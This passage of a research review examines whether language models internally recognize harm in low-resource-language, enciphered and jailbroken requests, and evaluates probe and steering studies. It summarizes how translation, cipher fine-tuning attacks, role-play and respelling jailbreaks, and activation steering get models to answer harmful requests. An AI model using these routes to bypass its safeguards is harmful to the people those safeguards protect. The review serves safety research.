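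They also report that harmful requests the models answered always lay between the refused harmful requests and the harmless ones. To test whether this position mattered, they took the difference between the average activations of answered and refused harmful requests and used it to steer the models in six languages. Subtracting it from answered requests made the models refuse at least 75% of them. Adding it to refused requests made the models answer 20% to 100% of them, depending on the model and language.

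The position evidently affects refusal, but the experiment can't show that the models were unsure whether the requests were harmful. Both groups in the comparison contained harmful requests and differed in whether the model refused, so the difference between them may represent refusal alone. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where a model identifies harm, and cite Zhao and colleagues, who separate harmfulness from refusal. The experiment's six languages did not include Yoruba.

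### Scores that fall but still separate

Aziz and colleagues tested recognition more directly. They computed one harmfulness direction from final-token activations, pooling requests in the ten high-resource languages, and used it to score requests in the other 13. The AUROC should have been close to 0.5 if activations for low-resource languages contained no usable information about harm or held it along an unrelated direction. It was above 0.85 in most languages, and they describe even the weakest low-resource results as "far above chance".

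If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would misclassify about 23% of each group at the best threshold. Qwen refused an average of 28.8% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. In a language with that refusal rate, the probe would flag about 77% of harmful requests, so at least 48% would be recognized but not refused. Failure to recognize harm could explain the lack of refusal for at most 23% of harmful requests. Both figures assume that the probe detects harm rather than something else.

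The most visible change was that harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, though they still tended to score above harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues found this in all three models. This shift need not lower AUROC, but a model that refuses only above a threshold suited to English will answer many harmful requests in languages where scores are lower. The paper's steering tests support this explanation, since adding more of the direction restored refusal.

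If the final token belongs to the chat template, the direction may partly track refusal, because Zhao and colleagues found refusal more visible than harmfulness at that position. But the direction can't simply track whether the model ends up refusing. Qwen refused harmful and harmless Amharic requests at almost the same rate, so a direction that reflected only those decisions would have an AUROC near 0.5 in Amharic. It could still reflect an inclination to refuse that is stronger for harmful requests but seldom strong enough to produce a refusal. The model would still have to distinguish the two kinds of request somewhere, so this would count as recognition in the weak sense that the information is decodable.

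Bad translation could also lower the scores. If a request loses its harmful meaning when translated into Yoruba, it should score lower, and a model that answers it has not failed. Both groups checked for this by translating the requests back into English and measuring how close they were in meaning to the originals. On a scale up to 100, Wang and colleagues report 72.4 for harmful Yoruba requests, their lowest value for any language, and Aziz and colleagues report 91.8. Aziz and colleagues kept Wang and colleagues' Yoruba translations, so the difference probably comes from how each group did the check. The check doesn't measure whether the requests read naturally to a Yoruba speaker, as Aziz and colleagues acknowledge.

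### How both findings can hold

Clusters can move closer together and still be separable, because the silhouette score and AUROC measure different things. The silhouette score uses distances between whole activations, which depend on topic, length and wording as well as harm. AUROC uses only each request's position along one direction. Suppose that topic and wording alone put any two requests 10 units apart, and that every harmful request also lies 2 units further along the harmfulness direction than every harmless one. The distance within a group is 10, and the distance between groups is

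√(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2

The silhouette score is then (10.2 − 10) / 10.2, or about 0.02, which looks like no separation, even though the AUROC is 1.0 because every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. The plots in which Wang and colleagues saw weaker clusters have a similar limitation. They were made with principal component analysis, which reduces each activation to the few dimensions along which the data vary most, and those may not be the dimensions that best separate harmful from harmless requests.

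Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues may have observed the same thing. Suppose harmless requests score about 1, refused harmful requests about 9 and answered harmful requests about 5. The answered requests then lie between the other two sets, as Wang and colleagues found, and score lower than harmful requests usually do, as Aziz and colleagues found. One could describe a score of 5 as indecision or as recognition too weak to cause a refusal. Which description fits better depends on how many harmless requests in the same language also score 5, and AUROC measures that more directly than a cluster's position does.

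Apart from Yoruba, Wang and colleagues measured clusters only in languages where the models usually refused. On Llama, German requests had less than half the silhouette score of English ones, but Llama complied with only 3.5% of the German requests. Models can evidently refuse reliably even when the clusters are weaker, so weaker clusters alone can't explain what happened in Yoruba.

For these three models, the AUROC results make it unlikely that harm information is missing in most of the languages tested. They do not show that translation leaves the information intact. The downward shift that Aziz and colleagues report is a change in the signal, and with an AUROC of 0.85 the model could still fail to recognize a substantial minority of harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues call the earlier explanation "incomplete", which fits the evidence better than "wrong" would. Their title goes further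 by contrasting action and representation without qualification.

### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a degraded representation. It studies models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Most of the harmful requests came from Do-Not-Answer, an English dataset of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions and also wrote localized versions that kept the harmful intent but used expressions natural in each language.

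Oppong and colleagues took the difference of means between harmful and safe requests at the final input token, once in English and once in each target language. Writing the two differences as r_en and r_target, they asked how much of the English difference reappeared in the other language:

retained component = (r_en · r_target) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The value for English is 100% by definition. A value of zero means the target-language difference is perpendicular to the English one, and a negative value means harmful requests scored lower than safe ones, on average, along the English direction.

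They report this figure at layer 16 for three models in all four languages, 12 combinations in all. For literal translations, it was below 10% in 11 of the combinations, ranging from −7.4% (Amharic on Llama and Swahili on Mistral) to 8.6% (Twi on Qwen2.5). The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27.3%. Results for localized requests were similar.

Harmful and safe requests can have different activations even when the retained component is low. This component equals the cosine between the two differences, r_target and r_en, multiplied by the length of r_target relative to r_en. Dividing the published values by the published cosines gives a relative length between 28% and 60% in all 12 combinations. The average harmful and safe activations therefore differed in every language, but mostly in a direction unlike the English one. A probe trained on Twi might detect harm that doesn't show up along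 the English direction, but the difference could also reflect something other than harm, such as topic.

Oppong and colleagues interpret their results partly as the models' failure to connect understanding to safety behaviour, in language close to that of Aziz and colleagues. They cite the similarity between the literal and localized differences (cosines of 0.95 or higher) as a sign that the models encode the concepts. This is weak support because both differences subtract the same average of safe requests, which makes their directions more similar regardless of what the model understands, and because the two versions of a request share most of their content.

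The researchers trained a probe on English, and it assigned fairly high probabilities of harm to Swahili requests on both Llama and Mistral. This was in line with the retained component on Llama, but on Mistral the Swahili difference pointed slightly away from the English one (cosine −0.15). They take this to mean that a probe can respond to broadly unsafe-looking features even when the English refusal direction is not active.

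The distance between a model's activations for English requests and for their translations is a poor guide to whether it will refuse the translations. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) measured this distance in Llama-3-8B as one minus the cosine similarity between the average activations for harmful requests in English and in each other language. Arabic was among the furthest from English, at 0.90, yet the model refused 90% of the harmful Arabic requests. It refused 30% of those in Igbo, which was the closest language at 0.41. An average activation reflects the language of a request as well as its content, so a large distance does not necessarily mean that safety information has been lost.

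Faruna's figures warrant caution. Faruna reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests, whereas Aziz and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 82.5% for the chat version of that model on different requests. Faruna's comparison of distance with refusal also uses only six languages.

### Understanding the request

Some replies that look like failures to act on recognized harm may come from models that could barely process the language. Native speakers who read the outputs for Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's Amharic replies often contained corrupted script or switched into Chinese or Japanese. Its Twi replies drifted into French, Wolof or Yoruba. This casts doubt on the most extreme figure from Aziz and colleagues, who found that Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests. Many of its replies to the other 95.6% may have been neither refusals nor useful answers.

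The readers also found a clear counterexample, in which Mistral evidently understood a harmful Swahili request, since it answered in coherent, grammatical Swahili. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the model also understood the intent and failed only to connect it to refusal, but the reply alone doesn't establish that.

Poor comprehension may also affect the activations. A tokenizer built mostly on English text breaks Amharic words into many small pieces, and Oppong and colleagues say this probably distorted their measurements before any safety processing. They stress that their evidence is correlational, since they did not intervene on the activations.

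### A conflict over Swahili and Amharic

The choice of statistic does not explain all of the disagreement. Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5 on Swahili and Amharic. Aziz and colleagues report that a direction from high-resource languages separates harmful from harmless requests well above chance. Oppong and colleagues report retained components of about −1% in both languages for literal translations, meaning that harmful requests scored no higher than safe ones along the English direction. These results could not both hold for the same direction and requests.

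Layer depth is an unlikely explanation on Qwen, since the groups used layers 15 and 16. Their layers may have been further apart on Llama, at 10 and 16. The difference between their directions is a more likely explanation. Aziz and colleagues averaged over ten languages, which should cancel some features specific to English, whereas Oppong and colleagues used only English. Applying both directions to the same requests would show how much this matters.

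The two datasets also contain different kinds of requests. PolyRefuse pairs instructions that are mostly blunt about their harmful purpose with ordinary Alpaca tasks, which differ from them in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. Do-Not-Answer consists of questions, some of which may sound less alarming. A direction that partly tracks alarming subject matter would do well on PolyRefuse and worse on Do-Not-Answer. The AUROC values that suggest models recognize harm all come from comparisons with harmless requests that are similarly easy to tell apart from harmful ones, so they may overstate how well the models recognize harm itself.

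## Do the probes measure harmfulness or surface cues?

A probe's AUROC depends on the choice of harmless prompts, called negatives. Easy negatives, such as the everyday Alpaca tasks in PolyRefuse, clearly differ from the harmful prompts. Hard negatives are worded to resemble harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues used easy negatives.

### Surface cues in English

Studies of English prompts show that a probe could be highly accurate by relying on surface cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of the prompt in seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. But a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences, without using a language model, was usually more than 95% accurate.

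The probes often failed on unfamiliar datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on harmful questions and the harmless Alpaca instructions, flagged only 0.4% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, another English dataset. It may have learned to tell questions from instructions. A badly placed threshold could explain part of the failure, since this test measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold, rather than AUROC.

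Wang, Wei and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless, so the probes had evidently learned phrasing typical of harmful datasets.

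The probes also responded to alarming words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in *XSTest* (2023). The dataset also contains 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by small edits, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process".

Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts and almost all of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to capture this understanding. But the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and a similar collection, so this test was also easy.

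*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used harder comparisons. Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested them on 70 matched pairs. Each pair contained a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, in similar wording. For example, one request might be for help analysing a malicious program during an authorized investigation, and the other for help deploying it.

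| Classifier | Training examples | AUROC, AdvBench against safe XSTest | AUROC, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes, five models | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Text only, words or characters | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976 to 0.987 | 0.535 to 0.567 |
| Activation probes, three models | Other matched pairs | Not applicable | 0.980 to 0.995 |
| Text only, three kinds | Other matched pairs | Not applicable | 0.908 to 0.955 |

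The activation probes lost much of their accuracy on the matched pairs but kept more than the text-only classifiers, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain what they had learned. Training on matched pairs restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the activations contained information that separated the pairs, which the first probes had not learned to use. That information may not reflect an understanding of harm, since text-only classifiers also did well after the same training, and adding activation scores did not measurably improve them. Language models drafted the pairs and Schwarz labelled them without a second human annotator, so some cues in the wording may come from how Schwarz built the set.

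Schwarz's probes separated the safe XSTest questions from AdvBench almost perfectly, but the probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues flagged many of those questions as harmful. How hard a harmless prompt is to classify depends on which harmful prompts it is compared with and on how the researchers trained the probe and set its threshold.

### Hard negatives in nine languages

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether the choice of negatives explains the apparent success of probes across languages. They built two sets of English prompts, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy set combined AdvBench with Alpaca, and the hard set came from XSTest. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the hard one, so length alone partly distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the easy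 set.

They translated both sets into nine languages with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a small machine-translation model. For each set, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the English activations at each layer and kept the probe with the highest English AUROC. They then used that probe to score the translations, without training on any other language. They did this for both models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B.

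| Language | Resource tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
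| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy set, the English probes worked almost as well in most languages as in English, much as Aziz and colleagues had found. On the hard set, they still worked in high- and medium-resource languages but not in low-resource ones. Scores on Qwen fell by only 0.007 in French but by about 0.2 in both Swahili and Telugu. In Amharic, the score fell to 0.561, with a 95% confidence interval (0.496 to 0.601) that includes chance. The average drop on Qwen was 0.017 for high-resource languages, 0.042 for medium-resource ones and 0.276 for low-resource ones. On Aya, the average drops were 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251.

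Balani and Panda conclude that the harmfulness representation itself degrades in low-resource languages. They argue that Aziz and colleagues found it intact only because the harmless prompts in that study were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones.

### Translation quality and tokens per word

Poor translation could produce the same pattern, so Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a measure of overlap in short character sequences. Amharic had the lowest score, 55.5. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about 68, yet their losses on Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019, respectively. Resource tier still predicted the loss after they controlled for chrF, with a partial correlation of 0.695 on Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.709 on Aya (p = 0.032).

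They also measured fertility, the average number of tokens that a model's tokenizer produces per English word of the original prompt. On Qwen it ranged from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu. After they controlled for both fertility and chrF, the partial correlation with tier dropped to 0.280 on Qwen (p = 0.465) and 0.419 on Aya (p = 0.261), neither of which is significant. Fertility was not significant either after they controlled for tier and chrF. Hindi suggests that fertility isn't the whole explanation, because its fertility on Qwen (5.34) was slightly higher than Amharic's (5.16), yet it lost only 0.069. With nine languages, the analysis can't separate the effects of tier and fertility.

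Even the result that controls only for translation quality is weaker than reported. The published p-values match the formula for a simple correlation across nine points, but a partial correlation has one fewer degree of freedom for each factor controlled for. The corrected p-value for tier is about 0.056 on Qwen and 0.049 on Aya.

### What else changed with the negatives

Balani and Panda write that the 200 harmful prompts in their hard set are XSTest's contrast set, which they describe as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. According to *XSTest*, the contrast prompts are unsafe. If the prompts labelled harmful had also been safe, the test could not have measured harmfulness. The group sizes match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, so Balani and Panda probably labelled the data correctly and described it wrongly.

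More seriously, the two conditions differ in more than their harmless prompts. The harmful prompts also change, from AdvBench to XSTest, and Balani and Panda trained a new probe on each set. The probed layer moves from 13 to 23 of 28 on Qwen and from 3 to 20 of 32 on Aya. English probes might transfer less well from late layers, whatever the prompts. Testing both sets at both layers would show how much of the loss comes from depth.

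Every test prompt was also a translation of a prompt the probe had seen in English during training. With 450 examples and more than 3,500 dimensions, a probe can partly memorize individual prompts, and a good French translation may produce an activation close enough to the English one that the probe gives it the same label. High scores in French could therefore reflect memorization as well as harmfulness. The drop in Amharic could mean that the model no longer matches the translation to the original, which would be a failure to understand the text, not specifically a failure to recognize harm.

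XSTest is also unusually difficult to translate, because many of its safe questions depend on English homonyms and figures of speech. A translator that takes "kill" literally may turn a safe question into a strange or violent one. It may then restore the original English word when translating back, so chrF would stay high even though the translated question no longer fits its label. The matched chrF scores for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese do not rule this out. Balani and Panda also ran both models with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and did not check whether the rounding affects some languages more than others.

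Finally, they did not train a probe on any of the target languages. In Schwarz's experiment, training on matched pairs recovered a distinction that a transferred probe had mostly missed. A probe trained on Amharic might do the same, which would mean the information is present but along a different direction. If that probe also failed, the claim that the representation degrades would have much better support.

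On the easy set, Qwen's activations separated blunt harmful requests from everyday tasks even in Amharic. A model could use that signal to refuse such requests without refusing ordinary ones. Despite the hard-negative results, then, a complete lack of usable signal can't explain why Qwen answers them. It is less certain that the signal represents harm. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.79 misclassifies about 28% of each group at the best threshold, and one with an AUROC of 0.561 misclassifies about 46%. There is modest evidence that the English harm distinction survives translation into Swahili and Telugu, and almost none for Amharic.

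### Evidence before the last token

A harmful request may leave a trace earlier in the prompt even when a probe gives the end of the prompt a low score. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final prompt token in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes detected about 95% of plain harmful requests. When Doda placed the same kind of request inside jailbreak templates, detection fell to 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 86.9% on Mistral-7B and 63.6% on OLMo3-7B. Wider probes did not reliably improve detection.

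Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. Of the 696 prompts that the probes had missed across the three models, Doda could locate the original request in 279. In all 279, the probe's score rose above the threshold within the request, then fell below it by the final token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final token.

A high score at one token is poor evidence that the model recognized harm, because the probes also fired somewhere in every safe XSTest question. On Llama, the highest score in each of those questions also averaged 0.998.

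Better evidence came from modeling how activations change over the whole prompt. Doda fitted one such model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless prompts, then compared how likely each made a new sequence of activations. This method caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the final-token probe had missed, while flagging 6% to 15% of the safe XSTest questions. The activations across the prompt therefore contained information that distinguished most of these jailbreaks. Doda tested English jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether the same happens in Amharic or Telugu. Balani and Panda could not have detected it because they read only the final token.

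### One construction with two names

The right label for a direction also depends on the token position it is taken from. Several cross-lingual studies measure harmfulness at the end of the prompt, although Zhao and colleagues found refusal more visible there.

| Study | Token | Authors' name for what they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Post-instruction tokens | Refusal direction |
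| Wang, Wang and colleagues, on PolyRefuse | Post-instruction tokens | Refusal direction |
| Oppong and colleagues | Final input token | Refusal direction |
| Aziz and colleagues | Final token | Harmfulness direction |
| Balani and Panda | Last token of the chat template | Harmfulness representation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Last token of the user's text | Harmfulness direction |

Aziz and colleagues follow the method of Arditi and colleagues and of the PolyRefuse study. They chose the layer where removing their direction most reduced refusal. The direction may well carry information about harm, but a method that selects for control over refusal can't show that the direction mainly represents harm.

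Balani and Panda cite Zhao and colleagues to support their claim that the probe targets harmfulness rather than refusal, pointing out that it reads the prompt and not the generated response. But Zhao and colleagues drew that distinction between two positions within the prompt, the end of the user's text and the end of the template, and Balani and Panda used the one associated with refusal.

This suggests another explanation for their result. If the final token largely reflects an inclination to refuse, a probe trained there on English may learn which requests the model tends to refuse. In Amharic, where Qwen refuses almost nothing, the scores for harmful and harmless requests would then move closer together even if the model had recognized the harm earlier. Balani and Panda did not report refusal rates, which would have helped to test this. But refusal can't be the whole explanation, because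 their easy-set AUROC in Amharic was still 0.977.

The choice of tokens can substantially change the direction a probe finds, even within one layer. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared a direction from the last post-instruction token with one based on the maximum activation over the content tokens. The two were 73 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.29), and removing one left detection based on content tokens essentially intact. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the method, not a unique feature of the model. Studies that disagree about whether "the harmfulness direction" survives translation may therefore be measuring different directions.

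### What counts as a refusal

The size of the gap between recognition and refusal depends on the judge of the replies as well as on the probe. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and answers the other ten harmfully. For the same requests in a low-resource language, it produces these replies:

| Reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Refuses because the request is harmful | 30 |
| Gives a harmful answer | 35 |
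| Misunderstands the request or produces unusable text | 25 |
| Says it can't answer in that language | 10 |

The gap between the languages is 60 points when a judge counts only genuine refusals, 50 when it also counts statements about language difficulty, and 25 when it counts harmful answers instead. If a probe flags 80 of the low-resource requests, at least 50 are flagged but not refused. At most 35 of those 50 can have produced harmful answers, so the model failed to give a useful reply to at least 15.

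*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* shows that small models often avoid giving a harmful answer without genuinely refusing. It separates genuine refusals from "language deflection", in which a model declines because of the language, and from failure to produce a usable answer. In one test, models had to answer an English request in the language of a translated web page. For four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, genuine refusals made up 40.0% of non-harmful responses in Chinese and Hindi but only 17.9% in Igbo and Swahili, where deflections and failed answers made up 79.2%. For larger open models and closed ones, at least 70% of non-harmful responses were genuine refusals in every language tested. Most of the models in the cross-lingual probe studies fall in the 3 to 14 billion range, where non-harmful responses were least likely to be genuine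 refusals.

Misunderstanding also changed the apparent effect of translating requests. The small models' rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. Their estimated refusal rate stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The researchers then separated requests whose goal the model could summarize from those it could not, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. Harmful answers stayed roughly level on the understood requests (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages) and fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on the rest. Counting unusable answers as refusals would therefore have made a loss of capability look like an improvement in safety.

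No human checked the automated audit's categories, and the models answered after retrieving a web page, so the audit's percentages shouldn't be used to correct refusal rates from ordinary chat. Aziz and colleagues' judge counted unusable text as non-refusals, which inflates the number of requests that appear recognized but unrefused. It also wrongly labeled some responses as refusals, which lowers that number.

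### Controls for a convincing probe study

Researchers should change one thing at a time, testing the same harmful requests against easy and hard negatives with the same probe at the same layer, then repeating the comparison at other layers. Native speakers should write or check the hard negatives as matched pairs in each language, because a translated English pun may not keep its label. No request should appear in the training set in one language and in the test set in another.

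Each language also needs two comparison classifiers. A text-only classifier shows how well harmfulness can be predicted from wording alone. A probe trained on the target language shows whether poor transfer is due to missing information or to an English direction that doesn't fit. For hard negatives, this probe should be trained on matched pairs, since Schwarz's results show that a probe trained on easy examples can miss usable information.

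To separate harmfulness from refusal, the study should report results for both the last token of the user's text and the last post-instruction token. It should also calculate AUROC on only the requests that the model answered, both harmful and harmless. A probe that merely tracked the final decision to refuse could not tell these apart, because the model refused none of them. Steering along the direction in the target language, combined with a task such as Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, could show whether steering changes the model's judgment of harm or only its willingness to answer.

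The replies need at least four labels: refusal, harmful answer, language deflection and unusable answer. Native speakers should check a sample in every language. A comprehension question for each request would show whether the model could identify what the user wanted. A request is good evidence that the model recognized harm without refusing only if the model answers that question correctly, the probe separates the request from its matched harmless version, and the reply provides the harmful help.

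## Do models recognize harm in encoded, respelled and mixed-language requests?

A model can represent the harm in an encoded request only if it can decode at least some of the text. The same is true of translated requests, but a chat model has usually been trained on some text in the language, whereas it may never have been trained on a particular cipher. If the model can't decode a request, its activations may reflect the length or format of the text but not what the user wants. Its reply is then not evidence that it recognized harm, whether or not it refuses.

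### Models that learned to read a cipher

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after it learned to read each of five ciphers. They had trained four kinds of probe to detect harmful requests about biology from the original model's activations on plain-text conversations. For each cipher, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on ordinary chat conversations in that cipher and on examples explaining how to encode and decode it. They then enciphered the user's text in their test conversations and ran the probes, without retraining them, on both versions of the model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four probes.

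| What the cipher did | AUROC, original model | AUROC, model trained on the cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Turned characters into numbers | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Reordered the letters in each word | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Turned letters into grid positions | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Replaced letters with other letters | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

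He and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on plain text, so learning the cipher restored nearly all of the signal. The probes can't have relied on quirks of the enciphered text, because their training data included none. Most likely, a model that can decode a cipher represents the content in much the same way as it represents plain text.

It is less clear what in the content the probes detected. He and colleagues don't name the test set for the cipher experiment. Their plain-text result is close to the same probe's result on a set that mixed English jailbreak attempts with harmless everyday conversations, which are easy to tell apart. If the cipher test used that set, the probes may have detected the topic of dangerous biology instead of harmful intent. All of the probes did worse on 448 harmless prompts that contained alarming biological terms, and the paper gives no separate cipher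 results for those prompts.

The experiment also didn't test decoding directly. He and colleagues infer from the probes' low scores, which they describe as near chance, that the original model couldn't read the ciphers. But every score was above 0.5, perhaps because the ciphers left the length of the text partly visible or because the model could read fragments. The scores tended to be highest for the cipher that swapped neighbouring letters, which changes the look of words least. The study measured only detection, so its results don't show whether the retrained models refused the requests that the probes flagged.

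*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes an experiment with models that did answer encoded harmful requests. The researchers simulated an attack on services that let customers fine-tune a company's model. They taught models a cipher with harmless text, then trained them to answer harmful requests in it. Seven of these attacks worked. Two other ciphers were more secure, and the researchers dropped them because the model couldn't produce harmful answers in them even after fine-tuning. They then trained a linear probe on last-token activations from several fine-tuned models. It detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, even in ciphers and families of ciphers left out of its training.

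These requests are weaker evidence of recognized but unrefused harm than they appear, because the benchmark gave the models with cipher training only harmful enciphered requests. The researchers measured false alarms with ordinary questions put to other models, which they had fine-tuned for harmless purposes. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the cipher, or some trace of cipher training, without detecting harm. The comparison by He and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because the cipher was present both times and only the model's ability to read it changed.

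The same gap affects a second finding. The researchers concluded that harmfulness occupies a whole subspace of activation space because they could read harm with perfect accuracy along at least 100 perpendicular directions. But enciphered text in a specially trained model differs in many ways from plain text in an ordinary one, and those differences could produce many successful directions even if harm itself occupied only one. Giving the cipher-trained models harmless enciphered requests as well would show how many of the directions depend on harm.

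In both studies the researchers trained the model to read the cipher. A model that picked up Base64 from web pages, without such training, may decode it less completely. It may also decode the text only as it writes its reply, in which case a probe at the end of the prompt would miss any representation of harm that forms a few tokens later. The second study's models had also learned to answer harmful requests. Their failure to refuse came from that training, so it doesn't explain why an ordinary safety-trained model would answer an encoded request.

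### When a missing answer is not a refusal

Orgad and colleagues tested encoded requests on models with no special training in the codes, to check whether pruning had removed the ability to produce harmful content. They encoded the requests in Base64, in ROT13 (a simple letter-substitution cipher), and in a combination of the two. They measured the replies, not the activations. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives a high score only to specific, relevant help with the harmful request. This is a sensible measure of harm, but a model that can't decode the request will score close to zero even without a safeguard. If the original model seldom understood the encoded requests, pruning can't reduce its harmful answers to them by much.

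Counting every reply other than a refusal as a success causes the opposite error. Suppose a model receives 100 encoded harmful requests, refuses 10, answers 5 harmfully and misreads the other 85. It looks safe if judged by its 5% rate of harmful answers, but dangerous if judged by its 90% rate of non-refusal. If a separate decoding test shows that the model could read only 12 of the requests, including the 5 it answered harmfully, then its rate of harmful answers to requests it could read is 5 out of 12, or 42%. Small open models are the easiest to probe but also the most likely to fail such a decoding test.

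Respelled requests are easier to read than Base64, but they too produced few harmful answers from small models. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven open chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful requests. Two types respelled the request, one by leaving out vowels and the other by replacing some letters with symbols. A third mixed English with Italian. All three succeeded less than 20% of the time on every model. On Vicuna 13B, the two respellings succeeded with 18% and 19% of requests, compared with 97% for a role-playing prompt. The models may have understood the altered requests and refused them, or they may not have understood them.

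Automated judges scored one type of jailbreak as 100% successful on Llama 3 8B, but Ball and colleagues found that the model was repeating the question without answering it. They left that result out of their later analysis. This kind of repetition would be just as easy to miss in replies to encoded requests.

### Do jailbreaks reduce the harm signal?

Ball and colleagues also examined whether successful jailbreaks make a request look less harmful inside the model. They computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction, using harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words and the sentence structure. They then measured how closely a request's activation matched that direction with and without a jailbreak.

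Successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal noticeably in most of the models, with the largest reductions in Vicuna 13B and much smaller ones in MPT 7B. But the size of the reduction did not predict success. Jailbreaks that placed the request among other writing tasks lowered the signal most, yet they were not the most successful. A role-playing prompt succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B with a fairly small reduction. Ball and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may recognize the harm but fail to trigger a refusal, or that its tendency to follow instructions may be stronger than its tendency to refuse.

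An intervention by Ball and colleagues also gave mixed results. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change it made to the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed successful jailbreaks, including those of other types. On Vicuna 13B, only about 2% of these jailbreaks still worked. When they first removed the harmfulness component from the change they subtracted, 48% still worked. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 66% working. Reducing the harm signal was therefore a large part of what the jailbreaks had in common on this model, though not all of it. On MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness component made almost no difference.

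The direction may partly represent refusal, since adding it to harmless requests made the models refuse. Ball and colleagues repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over every token in the prompt. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT, but they supported similar conclusions.

We can learn little about encodings from these results. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13, and their main comparison of harm signals covers only the types of jailbreak that worked on most of the four more vulnerable models, which excludes both kinds of respelling and the mixture of English and Italian. They also measured how translating a request into Italian changed the activations, and this change was much less similar to those caused by successful jailbreaks. But Italian requests rarely got past the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what happens inside a model when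 a change of language does get past them.

### Four versions of the same request

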